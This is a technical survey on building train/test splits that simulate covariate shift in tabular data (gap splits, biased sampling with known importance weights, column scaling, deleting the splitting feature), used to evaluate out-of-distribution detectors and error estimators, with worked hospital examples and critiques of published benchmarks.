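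| Method | Energy, random splits | Energy, gap splits | Naval, random splits | Naval, gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| MFVI | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| FCVI | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.08 | 3.19 | 2.20 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |

A normal prediction's log-likelihood drops by z²/2 when the true value lies z predicted standard deviations from the mean. The ordinary network assumes the same noise everywhere, so if that noise is about the same in both tests, the fall from 5.48 to −260.25 means its typical error on the naval gaps is about √(1 + 2 × 265.7) ≈ 23 predicted standard deviations. MFVI did no better on the gaps, although it was among the best methods on random splits. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged,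 its log-likelihood on naval fell to −1,961.52.

Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on random splits without failing catastrophically on the gaps. Their figures support a weaker claim. On naval, linearised Laplace lost 22 points of log-likelihood, and FCVI and sampled Laplace both did better on the gaps with this architecture, though worse on random splits. On energy, the standard errors are large. The ordinary network's mean of −104.53 has a standard error of 61.60, about what two or three disastrous splits out of eight would produce. Two-layer MFVI networks scored −23.42 and −29.98, which Foong and colleagues count as within one standard error of the best result.

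On the other seven tables, MFVI and linearised Laplace performed about equally well on the gap splits, and the ordinary network was competitive on three of them. The evidence for overconfidence therefore comes mostly from two tables, although a simpler experiment also supports it. Foong and colleagues trained the methods on two separate clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. MFVI's error bars were about as wide between the clusters as inside them, while linearised Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, gave wider error bars between the clusters.

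They also explain the failure mathematically. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and independent output weights. The variance of its prediction at input x is

Var[y(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · φ(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b],

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, φ(a) = max(0, a), wᵢ is the unit's output weight and b is a constant term. Each aᵢ is linear in x, so each φ(aᵢ(x))² is a convex function, one that never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is also convex. If the variance is 0.01 at age 38 and 0.01 at age 66, it can be at most 0.01 at age 51, so this network cannot be more uncertain in the gap than at both edges.

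The proof covers only this restricted network, but in the one-dimensional experiment a ReLU network with uncertain input weights also had convex variance. More generally, a network can be uncertain in a gap only if its weights vary together. Changing one weight moves the curve in the gap but worsens the fit at its edges unless other weights compensate. MFVI assumes the weights are independent, so it cannot represent this compensation.

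### Later work on the same splits

*Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) uses Foong's gap splits. A neural linear model trains a network, then replaces its last layer with a Bayesian linear regression, which needs no approximation. Versions that learned the network's features in the ordinary way failed on energy and naval, as ordinary networks had before them. A version that learned the features by maximising the probability of the training data, with a penalty on large weights, did worst. The best by far was a two-layer model that also treated the noise level as uncertain and tuned its settings by Bayesian optimisation. Without tuning, most of the models did significantly worse on both random and gap splits, so a method's poor result on these splits may be due to its settings.

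Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, tested a correction that can be applied after any Bayesian training method. It increases the assumed spread of the weights for inputs far from the nearest training row, measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer. They applied it to variational inference on gap splits of five tables. It changed little on Boston housing, concrete, energy and red wine, often returning the same solution, but improved the log-likelihood considerably on naval. An average over the five tables would mostly reflect naval, so gap splits are better for detecting severe failures than for ranking methods that avoid them.

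The rankings above come from small networks, and newer methods exist, but underestimated uncertainty is still a research problem. *ELBOing Stein* (Rønning, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2025) addresses it in Stein variational gradient descent, which represents the distribution over weights with a set of interacting samples. The original method needs too many samples to keep its uncertainty from collapsing, even in modest networks, so the paper replaces each sample with a small distribution.

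### Choosing the feature to sort on

Foong and colleagues, like Mougan and Nielsen, sort on every feature in turn. This avoids cherry-picking, but many of the resulting splits may be harmless. If the hospital sorts patients by the last digit of their record number and removes the middle third, a model should be no less certain about the removed patients. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, therefore make gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the outcome. They chose six such inputs from three tables, including the amount of cement in a concrete mix and the number of rooms in a house.

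Their choice matters more because of how they score the models. They argue that log-likelihood is a poor measure of whether a model detects missing data. As an example, they show two models with nearly equal log-likelihoods, only one of which is uncertain in the gap. They instead compare the model's average uncertainty inside the gap with its uncertainty on held-out rows outside it. A confident, correct prediction in a gap along an irrelevant feature gets a good log-likelihood but scores badly on this measure, so the measure needs relevant features.

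Thakur and colleagues tested nine methods, including their own, LUNA, and a Gaussian process, which they treat as a gold standard. LUNA trains several regressors on one set of network features and penalises them for changing with the inputs in the same way, so that the features let the regressors disagree where data is missing. The table gives the average change in uncertainty inside the gap and the root mean square prediction error outside and inside it.

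| Gap feature | Gaussian process: uncertainty | Gaussian process: error outside → inside | LUNA: uncertainty | LUNA: error outside → inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht: Froude number (a measure of speed) | +72% | 1.89 → 1.37 | +59% | 1.16 → 0.57 |
| Concrete: cement | +76% | 6.01 → 6.21 | +56% | 5.50 → 7.12 |
| Concrete: superplasticizer | +119% | 5.91 → 8.01 | +416% | 4.92 → 10.13 |
| Boston: rooms per dwelling | −16% | 3.10 → 3.27 | −11% | 3.34 → 3.17 |
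| Boston: lower-status residents | −2% | 3.52 → 3.32 | +29% | 3.57 → 3.92 |
| Boston: pupils per teacher | +18% | 3.45 → 3.28 | +61% | 3.58 → 3.34 |

The printed formula for the change divides by the uncertainty inside the gap, so its result can never exceed 100%. The published percentages were presumably calculated using the uncertainty outside the gap as the divisor.

Thakur and colleagues report that only LUNA and a plain ensemble of networks were clearly more uncertain inside the gap on five of the six features. On the sixth, rooms per dwelling, all nine methods were less uncertain inside the gap, and the researchers conclude that every model struggled. But the errors of LUNA and the ensemble hardly changed there, so their confidence may have been justified. Houses with a middling number of rooms are probably also typical in other ways, while the two ends include the unusual ones. On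 the yacht data, errors were even lower inside the gap. A gap in a feature that correlates with the outcome therefore doesn't always make prediction harder, so a tester should measure the shift gap for each split before expecting a monitor to react.

Correlation can also miss relevant features. Both very low and very high heart rates are dangerous, so heart rate may have almost no linear correlation with death. If the hospital trained on the lowest and highest heart rates and tested on those in the middle, a model might learn that nearly every heart rate carries a high risk. A tester can find such features by shuffling one column's values among the rows and checking how much the model's error rises.

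Which features to sort on depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor estimates the model's error, irrelevant features are useful controls, because the monitor should not raise an alarm when the inputs shift and the error doesn't. The tester can then sort on every feature, provided the monitor is scored against the model's actual error, as Mougan and Nielsen do in their comparison of monitors. For a row-level detector scored by AUROC, the held-out rows count as OOD whether or not the feature is relevant. Averaging over all features would then mix failures that could hurt patients with failures that could not, so the tester should report relevant and irrelevant features separately.

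### Sorting on a principal component

Features often shift together. Older patients take more medicines, for example, but a split on age alone doesn't directly control the shift in medicines. A tester can instead sort on the first principal component, a weighted sum of columns chosen to vary as much as possible across the rows. The tester first scales each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For two positively correlated columns, the first principal component is then proportional to the sum of the two scaled values. The tester sorts the rows by this sum and cuts the list as before, into a gap split or a thirds split.

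The held-out rows need not be unusual in any one column. Under a gap split on age and number of medicines, a 25-year-old on seven medicines and an 85-year-old on none may both fall in the middle third, although both ages and both medicine counts occur in the training data. A monitor that checks columns one at a time may miss such patients.

Some detectors can miss the shift when rows are sorted by the first principal component and the middle segment is held out. A common type of detector learns the leading principal components of the training data, reconstructs each row from them and flags rows with high reconstruction error. Training on the two ends of the first component increases the variance along it, so the detector keeps that component. The held-out rows differ from the training rows mainly along this component, which the detector reconstructs without error, so its AUROC may be close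 to 0.5. This is little evidence of how well the detector would handle a shift in another direction.

Without scaling, the first principal component mostly follows the column with the largest numbers. Categorical columns need a numeric encoding, and the choice of encoding changes the component. Deleting the splitting feature no longer hides it, since any detector can recompute it from the columns that went into it. The component may also be unrelated to the outcome, so the shift gap needs checking here too.

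### Sorting on the outcome

A tester can apply the same cuts to the outcome, for example by training on short hospital stays and testing on long ones. This is a valid stress test, but it does not simulate covariate shift.

Suppose 78-year-olds with a certain set of symptoms stay between 4 and 16 days, with every length equally likely. The tester trains on stays of up to 8 days and holds out the longer ones. These patients stay 6 days on average in the training data and 12 in the held-out data. Their features are the same in both parts but their expected outcomes differ, so P(Y|X) has changed. A perfect model of the training data would predict 6 days and be 6 days short on average for the held-out patients.

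In general, write S = 1 for rows in the training part. If the tester assigns rows by their features alone, S adds no information about Y once X is known, so P(Y|X, S = 1) = P(Y|X), as long as the model keeps every feature that determined the split. If the tester assigns rows by their outcome, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y|X, S = 1) = P(Y|X) · P(S = 1|Y) / P(S = 1|X).

The extra factor sets the probability of every stay above 8 days to zero. In the example, one third of these patients are in the training part, so the factor makes each remaining length of stay three times as likely.

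Holding out a middle range of the outcome can make the shift gap negative. If the tester trains on stays of 4 to 8 and 12 to 16 days and holds out the stays in between, the average for these 78-year-olds is 10 days in both parts. A model that predicts 10 days is wrong by 2 to 6 days on every training patient but by at most 2 days on every held-out one, even though the distribution of outcomes for identical patients has changed completely. A detector that uses only the features cannot distinguish the training patients from the held-out ones, so its failure to flag the held-out patients is not evidence that it would miss a covariate shift.

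## Sampling rows with a chosen bias

A cutoff or a held-out category leaves the training data with no rows like the shifted ones. Many real shifts are milder. When the care home opens, the hospital sees more old patients than before, but it has always seen some. A tester can imitate a milder shift by sampling rows with probabilities that depend on their features, so that the shifted batch has more of some kinds of row and fewer of others.

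The method comes from research on sample selection bias, where some cases are more likely than others to end up in a dataset. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. Economists studied the problem first, and *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) formalised it for machine learning and examined how it affects well-known classifiers. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) proposed kernel mean matching, which finds weights that make the training rows resemble the test rows on average. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analysed how errors in such weights affect the resulting model. Researchers who propose corrections need to test them on biased data with a known answer, which they usually make from ordinary tables,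 and the same method works for testing out-of-distribution detectors.

### From acceptance probability to importance weight

Of the hospital's 10,000 patients, 8,000 are under 65. The tester could accept every patient aged 65 or over into the shifted batch and each younger patient with probability 0.25. The batch would then contain the 2,000 older patients and about 2,000 younger ones, the same age mix as after the care home opened. The pneumonia rate within each age group doesn't change, because the random draw ignores the diagnosis.

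In general, let p(x) be the density of the features in the table, a(x) the probability of accepting a row with features x, and A the average of a(x) over the table, which is the share of rows accepted. The accepted rows have density

q(x) = p(x) · a(x) / A.

If the training set is a random sample of the table, the importance weight is therefore

w(x) = q(x) / p(x) = a(x) / A.

In the hospital, A is 0.4, so the weights are the same as in the care home example, 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 for younger patients and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for older ones.

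As with a cutoff, P(Y|X) is the same among the accepted rows as in the whole table, because acceptance depends on X alone. This holds only if the model keeps the features that determine acceptance. If age is the only feature and the tester deletes it after sampling, the model has no input that separates the two groups, and the pneumonia rate among patients with identical inputs rises from 16% to 25%.

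### The rule min(1, 4x²)

Mazaheri, Jain and Bruck (2020), in *Robust Correction of Sampling Bias using Cumulative Distribution Functions*, compare methods for correcting covariate shift on data that they bias themselves. They take one of their biasing rules from a 2009 paper by Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama.

1. Scale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and pick one feature x at random.
2. Draw a row at random and accept it into the test set with probability min(1, 4x²).
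3. Remove the row from the table whether or not it was accepted.
4. Repeat until the test set has 500 rows.
5. Draw 100 training rows at random from what remains.

If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of rows accepted is

A = ∫₀^0.5 4x² dx + 0.5 = 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3,

and the weight of each row is its acceptance probability times 1.5.

| x | Probability of acceptance | Importance weight |
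|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 and above | 1 | 1.5 |

In the third step, the tester discards the rejected rows, so the remaining table is still a fair sample of the original. If the tester instead put the whole table through the rule and trained on the rejected rows, no training row would have x above 0.5, although three quarters of the test rows would. The split would have the gap in coverage that biased sampling is meant to avoid.

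Weighted averages are noisier than plain ones because rows with large weights dominate them. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the number of equally weighted rows that would give an average with the same variance, if outcomes are equally noisy everywhere. As a share of the real sample size, it is one divided by the average squared weight. Here the average squared weight is 1.5² × (∫₀^0.5 16x⁴ dx + 0.5) = 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35, so the share is 1/1.35, or 74%. Weighting the 100 training rows to estimate an average in the test population therefore gives about the same precision as 74 equally weighted rows.

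Few real features have evenly spread values. If the longest hospital stay is 100 days and most stays are under 10, most patients have x below 0.1, and the tester accepts fewer than 4% of them. Mazaheri and colleagues could not use the rule on their cancer, diabetes and banknote tables because these had too few rows to yield 500 accepted ones. A tester can avoid many of these rejections by replacing each value with its rank divided by the number of rows. This spreads the values evenly in any column without many ties, so the figures above apply.

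### Biasing the training set instead

Cortes and colleagues instead bias the training set and leave the test set as a fair sample, which is how a lender's data arises. This inverts the weight to A/a(x) and requires every kind of row to have a nonzero chance of acceptance.

The rule min(1, 4x²) works badly in this direction. The weight of a training row becomes 1/(6x²) for x below 0.5, which is about 17 at x = 0.1 and 1,667 at x = 0.01. The average squared weight is infinite, so the ratio of effective to actual sample size tends to zero as the data grows. Liu and Ziebart (2017) point out in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* that the known guarantees for importance weighting need a finite average squared weight, which real data often lacks.

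A rule with a floor avoids the problem. In a second experiment, Mazaheri and colleagues pick one feature and make training rows above its median four times as likely, or a quarter as likely, as those below it. Favouring the upper half gives weights of 0.625 above the median and 2.5 below it, and an effective sample size of 64%. On four of the five tables, the older correction methods did not significantly improve on an unweighted classifier. Mazaheri and colleagues describe some combinations of table and bias as too difficult for any method they tested. The shift may instead have done so little harm that there was nothing to correct. They publish errors only relative to the unweighted classifier's, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Publishing the shift gap for each biased sample would show which.

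Cortes and colleagues use a smoother rule. They project each row onto a random direction, calculate how many standard deviations it lies above the mean, z, and accept it for training with probability e^(4z)/(1 + e^(4z)). A row one standard deviation above the mean has a 98% chance of being accepted, and a row one below has a 1.8% chance. They know these probabilities, so they can compare estimated weights with the true ones. On a table of Californian house prices, the squared error relative to the variance of the outcome was 0.395 without weights, 0.360 with the true weights and 0.595 with kernel mean matching. Kernel mean matching gave worse predictions than no correction on four of the nine tables. A simpler estimate, which groups similar rows and counts how many in each group were accepted, improved predictions on all nine.

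These results describe shifts selected for being correctable, because Cortes and colleagues tried ten directions for each table and reported the one where the true weights helped most. Even then, the true weights sometimes did worse than estimated ones. On a table of computer activity, their error was 0.477, compared with 0.408 for the grouped estimate. This is probably because an accepted row one standard deviation below the mean counts about 55 times as much as a row one standard deviation above it, so a few rows dominate the fit. True weights are a good reference for judging estimated weights, but they don't set a lower limit on a model's error.

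### Sampling around a point on a principal component

A sampling rule based on one feature shifts the others only through their relationship to it. Liu and Ziebart instead bias a combination of features, using a six-step procedure they describe as similar to that of Huang and colleagues.

1. Divide the table into a training portion and a test portion according to one feature.
2. Find the principal components of each portion separately.
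3. Draw two random numbers, a and b.
4. Pick a component at random and compute each row's position m on it. Give the row a weight equal to the normal density at m, with mean min(m) + (max(m) − min(m))/a and standard deviation std(m)/b.
5. Draw the test rows from the test portion with probabilities proportional to these weights.
6. Draw the training rows from the training portion in the same way.

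The number a sets where the sample is centred on the component. At a = 2 the centre is halfway between the lowest and highest positions, and at a = 4 it is a quarter of the way up. Larger values of b cluster the rows more tightly. Liu and Ziebart drew 30 pairs of samples from each of four tables, with 100 training and 100 test rows in each pair.

The first step makes the design less suitable for benchmarking detectors. If it splits the rows at a threshold on the feature, the training and test rows share no values in that column, and the true weights are undefined however mild the bias in the later steps. Small tables are also a problem. The smallest one Liu and Ziebart used has 210 rows, so drawing 200 without replacement takes nearly all of them, and the weights can hardly affect which rows are chosen. Drawing with replacement keeps the bias but repeats some rows many times, and a detector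 that measures the distance to nearby rows may react to the copies.

A tester who wants overlap can skip the first step and set aside a random training sample. The tester then computes the components on that sample alone and applies the normal density only to the remaining rows. Each row's acceptance probability is a known function of its position on one component, and the weights are calculated as before.

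### The cap on row-level scores

Biased sampling complicates tests of row-level detectors because the label "OOD" only records which set a row went to, and even a perfect detector can't recover that from the row's features. Under the rule min(1, 4x²), for example, a test row with x = 0.8 could just as easily have been a training row.

The known weights show how well any detector could possibly do. The best ranking puts rows in order of w(x), because w(x) is how many times more common such a row is in the shifted batch than in the training data. If X and X′ are two random rows from the training distribution, the AUROC of this ranking is

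AUROC_max = ½ · E[max(w(X), w(X′))].

A pair with an OOD row at X and an ID row at X′ occurs w(X) times as often as a pair of ID rows at the same places. The ideal detector ranks the OOD row higher when w(X) is the larger of the two weights. Averaging over the two choices of which row is OOD, with ties counted as half, gives half of the larger weight. A tester can compute the average of this value over pairs of ID test rows from their weights, before training any detector.

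With a sampling weight of min(1, 4x²) on a feature spread evenly from 0 to 1, the highest possible AUROC is 0.66. The lowest possible FPR95 is 71%, since catching 95% of the shifted rows means flagging every row with x above 0.29. A detector with an AUROC of 0.62 on this split has therefore found most of the detectable shift.

A detector also needs information about the direction of the shift to reach the cap, and the training data alone doesn't provide it. If x is the only column and the training rows are spread evenly, a detector that scores rows by how rare they are gives every row the same score and gets 0.5. One that uses distance from the mean gets 0.44, because the accepted rows are slightly closer to the middle on average. Neither result means that the detector is faulty, since every test row lies within the range of the training data and a model may handle it well.

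The same shift is easy to detect in a batch. The accepted rows have an average x of 0.66, compared with 0.5 in the training data. The average of 100 unshifted rows has a standard error of about 0.03, so the average of 100 accepted rows is typically about five standard errors above the training average. Biased sampling is therefore much better for testing batch-level alarms and error estimates than for testing row-level detectors.

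### Severity and known shares

A tester can make the shift as strong or as weak as needed. Suppose the rows' positions on a component, measured in standard deviations from the mean, are normally distributed, and the tester accepts a row at position m with probability exp(−(m − c)²/2). The accepted rows' positions are then normally distributed with mean c/2 and variance ½, so moving c further from 0 strengthens the shift.

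| Centre c | Average position of accepted rows | Share of rows accepted | Effective sample size | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 55% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 26% | 44% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 19% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3% | 6% | 0.95 |

The strongest setting needs nearly 39,000 rows to produce a batch of 500, so on most tables the tester runs out of data before the rows become easy to tell apart. Combining several mild biases also makes the weights more uneven. If the tester makes rows above the median of one feature four times as likely to be sampled as rows below it, the effective sample size is 74%. Applying the same bias to five independent features lowers it to 21%, and applying it to ten lowers it to 5%.

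Limiting the weights to keep them reliable also limits how well a detector can identify shifted rows. Yu and Szepesvári assume that no weight exceeds some bound B, and the error bounds they prove grow with B. Under this assumption, the AUROC of any row-level detector is at most 1 − 1/(2B). With weights no larger than 1.5, that is 0.67. For a detector to reach 0.95, some rows must have a weight of at least 10.

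The tester can also control severity by mixing shifted rows into an unshifted batch. The tester trains on patients under 65, then builds a batch of 1,000 from 950 held-out younger patients and 50 older ones, so 5% of the rows are shifted. By repeating the test at 1%, 2% and 10%, the tester can find the smallest share that sets off a batch-level alarm. Because older patients were absent from training, the tester can still score row-level detectors on how well they separate the two groups. Labeling the whole batch OOD would make a good detector look poor. If a detector has an AUROC of R on the shifted rows alone, and those rows make up a share π of the batch, its AUROC on the whole batch is 0.5 + π(R − 0.5). With 5% shifted rows, a perfect detector gets 0.525.

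Knowing the true answer helps most with the third monitoring job, estimating the model's error. *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Portier, Truquet and Yamane, 2024) simulates training and test data from equations and compares each estimator with two references. One ignores the shift, and the other uses the true outcomes of the shifted rows, which no monitor would have. In a test that estimated the squared error of a fixed prediction rule, several weighting methods did not always beat the reference that ignored the shift. A method that gives each new row the outcome of its nearest training row came close to the reference that used the true outcomes. Sampling a table with a chosen bias provides both references with real outcomes, plus a third, the error estimate that uses the true weights. If this third estimate differs from the model's actual error on the shifted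 rows by more than chance would explain, the sampling has also changed P(Y|X), most likely because a column was deleted.

### Multiplying the values in a column

The tester can also scale one feature, multiplying it by 10, 100 or 1,000 without changing which rows are chosen, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did with intensive-care records. Unlike biased sampling, which changes how many rows of each kind there are, scaling usually creates rows of a kind that never occurred. Importance weights are undefined for those rows because the training data has no comparable ones, for example none with a heart rate of 850.

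When rows are corrupted artificially, the tester knows which ones were changed and has the original of each, so they can directly compare the same patient's scores before and after corruption. With biased sampling or a held-out group, the shifted and unshifted patients are different people, and some of the difference in scores may come from features unrelated to the intended shift.

The same factor shifts some columns much more than others. Suppose heart rate has a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 17. Multiplying by 10 moves an average patient to 850, which is 45 standard deviations from the mean. Base excess, a measure of the blood's acidity that can be positive or negative, might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. Multiplying that by 10 leaves about 16% of patients within two standard deviations of the mean. Values of 0 don't change at all. Two of the six younger patients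 in the ten-patient table take no regular medicines, so multiplying that column by 1,000 leaves a third of the corrupted rows identical to the originals. If a tester compares the six originals with their six scaled copies, no detector can get an AUROC above 0.94. A detector that flags the four changed rows and gives all the others the same score gets 0.83.

The tester should also apply the factor before any preprocessing. Once the column is standardised, an average patient has a value of 0, which multiplication leaves unchanged. Multiplying the raw value also tests whether the pipeline hides the fault, for example by capping values at the training maximum.

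Large factors mostly test whether a detector works at all. Smaller factors taken from real mistakes are harder to detect. For example, recording pounds in a column meant for kilograms multiplies a weight by 2.2, so a 70 kg patient appears to weigh 154 kg. Some real patients weigh that much, so the detector has to identify that the weight doesn't fit the patient's other measurements.

Scaling is also valid in tests of harm, provided the simulated event is a recording error. A real unit error changes a patient's recorded values but not their illness, so the old diagnosis is still the correct label. The drop in accuracy on the scaled rows then measures the damage such an error would do. The error changes P(Y|X), because a recorded weight of 154 kg now often belongs to a patient of 70 kg. An estimator that assumes pure covariate shift therefore cannot be relied on to get this error right. Biased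 sampling is the better test for a change in who arrives at the hospital.

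## What a split changes besides the inputs

Whether a feature-value split simulates covariate shift, as researchers usually present it, depends on whether the model sees the splitting feature. If the tester keeps that feature, P(Y|X) is the same in both parts, although testers often can't confirm this from the data. If the tester deletes it, P(Y|X) can change enough to mislead any method that assumes covariate shift.

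### Why P(Y|X) stays the same

The proof for sorted rows applies to cutoffs, held-out categories and biased sampling. When the tester assigns rows by their features alone, a row's assignment doesn't depend on Y once X is known, so P(Y|X) is the same in each part as in the whole table. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as the result of sampling training rows in proportions that depend on their features.

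P(Y|X) generally changes when the label affects which rows are sampled. *TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a tabular foundation model, which learns from many synthetic tables how to predict on new ones, and makes some of those tables by sampling rows in three ways. The first samples by feature values, which produces covariate shift. The other two use the label. One samples by label alone, which changes P(Y), and the other samples by features with different probabilities for each label, which changes P(X|Y).

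The proof also assumes that the model receives the features in the same form the split rule used. Suppose a pipeline rounds age down to the decade before passing it to the model, and the tester splits at exactly 65. Both parts contain patients recorded as in their sixties, but those in the training part are 60 to 64 and those in the shifted part are 65 to 69. If pneumonia is more common in the older group, P(Y|X) differs between the parts.

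### Parts that do not overlap

A tester can compare P(Y|X) only on inputs that occur in both parts of the split. If the tester splits the table at age 65 and keeps exact ages, the parts share no inputs, so the claim that P(Y|X) is unchanged is trivially true. Even if the hospital had used looser criteria to diagnose pneumonia in everyone over 65, the table would still have a single pneumonia rate for each age, and the split would still count as pure covariate shift.

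Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a general version of this. Where the training data has no rows, any P(Y|X) is consistent with it, so the usual measure of conditional shift is undefined and cannot be estimated from any sample. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, likewise compare P(Y|X) only on inputs that are reasonably common in both parts.

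Chen and Xia propose a replacement that is always defined. It pairs training rows with new rows so that the total distance between paired rows is as small as possible, then measures how much the outcomes in each pair differ. They use it to bound a model's error on the new data, but a tester can't use it to determine whether a split changed P(Y|X). Suppose age group is the only feature, and pneumonia rates are 10% for the young and 40% for the old. If the method has to pair younger patients with older ones, it gives a shift of 0.3, although P(Y|X) never changed.

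### Deleting the splitting feature

Let Z be the splitting feature, X the columns that remain after the tester deletes it, and S the part that a row belongs to. The outcome rate in part s is then an average over the values of Z:

P(Y|X, S = s) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) · P(Z = z|X, S = s).

The rates inside the sum are the same in both parts of the split, but their weights differ. Suppose a second hospital records only whether a patient has a fever and whether they are 65 or over. The tester trains on the younger patients, holds out the older ones and deletes the age column.

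| | Under 65 (training part) | 65 or over (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a fever | 50% | 80% |
| Pneumonia rate without a fever | 20% | 50% |
| Pneumonia rate with a fever | 60% | 60% |
| Pneumonia rate overall | 40% | 52% |

The pneumonia rate among patients without a fever rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The model receives the same input for all of these patients, so the split has created a conditional shift. The rate among patients with a fever doesn't change, because age is unrelated to pneumonia in that group.

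When Z has two values, the size of the conditional shift at a given X is the difference between the parts in the share of rows with Z = 1, multiplied by the difference in outcome rate between Z = 1 and Z = 0. A holdout makes the first difference 1, so the shift is the full 30 percentage points. If the tester instead used biased sampling, so that older patients made up 20% of the training patients without a fever and 60% of the shifted ones, the outcome rates would be 26% and 38%, a shift of 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

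An error estimator that assumes covariate shift will fail here. On the younger patients, who make up the training part, the model does best by predicting pneumonia for patients with a fever and no pneumonia for the rest, which gives an error of 30%. The importance weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for patients without a fever and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for those with one. Weighting the two groups' errors of 20% and 40% gives 0.5 × 1.6 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40% = 24%, so the estimator predicts a lower error on the older patients, but the actual error is 48%.

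In this example, a decision tree makes the same predictions for older patients whether or not the tester deletes the age column, because every training patient is under 65 and the tree could not split on that column. Deleting it does change how a monitor should behave. If the column is kept, older patients have no counterpart in training, so importance weights are undefined and an estimator should decline to give a figure. If it is deleted, the weights exist but lead to a wrong answer. A tester who deletes the splitting feature to make detection harder should not use the same split to grade error estimates that assume covariate shift.

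Cai and colleagues used US census data from West Virginia to train a model to predict who has a job, without education as an input. They tested it on people in Maryland, who tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case in which the researchers hadn't removed anything themselves. Their model predicted whether a person earns over $50,000, and its accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points between California and Puerto Rico. The dataset had no column for English proficiency, and adding one from the original survey reduced the drop to about 2 points. The same column brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a column that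 reduces the shift in P(Y|X) for one split may not help with another.

### Changes in how common the outcome is

A split usually changes P(Y) too, even when P(Y|X) stays the same, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, and the two parts have different input distributions.

This alone can change a model's accuracy. In the care home example, pneumonia rates are 10% for younger patients and 40% for older ones, so the best prediction for everyone is "no pneumonia". That prediction is right for 84% of the original patients and 75% of the new mix. The shift gap is 9 percentage points, even though P(Y|X) is unchanged, both age groups are in the training data, and no model using only age group could do better.

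The gap can also be negative. In the Adult census data, about 30% of men and 11% of women earn over $50,000. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is right for about 70% of men and 89% of women, so if it were trained on men and tested on women, it would appear to perform much better on the shifted data.

In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) examined how different kinds of shift relate to the drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data on 15 classification tasks. Each task separates training from OOD rows by a feature such as insurance type, admission source or school. Accuracy dropped more on tasks where outcome frequencies changed more (correlation 0.71). ID accuracy and the change in outcome frequencies together explained more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Measures of covariate and conditional shift had no clear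 relationship with the drop.

Those figures are less decisive than they look. Gardner and colleagues ran 19 methods, but models trained on the same task face the same change in P(Y), so the correlation rests on about 15 independent cases. Four of the tasks have much larger changes than the rest. They also chose only tasks where well-tuned models had a significant gap. And a change in P(Y) can come from either covariate or conditional shift, so the correlation doesn't identify the cause. It is still a good reason to report the outcome frequency in each part of the split next to the shift gap, which takes one line of code.

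It is also useful to compare the model with one trained on the shifted rows. Liu and colleagues calculate the relative regret, which is the original model's error on the shifted data divided by the lowest error that the same type of model can reach on that data, minus 1. In the care home example, it is 25%/25% − 1 = 0. The accuracy fell because the patients became harder to predict, and retraining would not help.

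### A classifier as a yardstick

A tester can measure how much a split shifted the inputs by training a domain classifier, an ordinary classifier that predicts which part of the split a row came from.

1. Take equal numbers of ID test rows and OOD rows, with exactly the columns that the detector will receive.
2. Divide them at random into two halves.
3. Train the classifier on one half and score the other, then swap the halves.
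4. Calculate the AUROC of these scores.

When the age column is deleted from the data of the hospital that records fever, the best classifier gives a higher score to patients without a fever. If we pair each OOD patient with each ID patient, only the ID patient has a fever in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of pairs, and the two have the same fever status in 50%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. With the age column kept, it is 1.

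When a split holds out a group, the AUROC of a classifier trained to separate that group from the other rows approximates the highest AUROC that any detector scoring one row at a time can reach. Under biased sampling, the known weights give this ceiling exactly. A weak classifier underestimates the ceiling, so it is worth trying at least one flexible model, such as gradient-boosted trees. If the OOD group is small, the estimate is noisy, and a detector may exceed it by chance.

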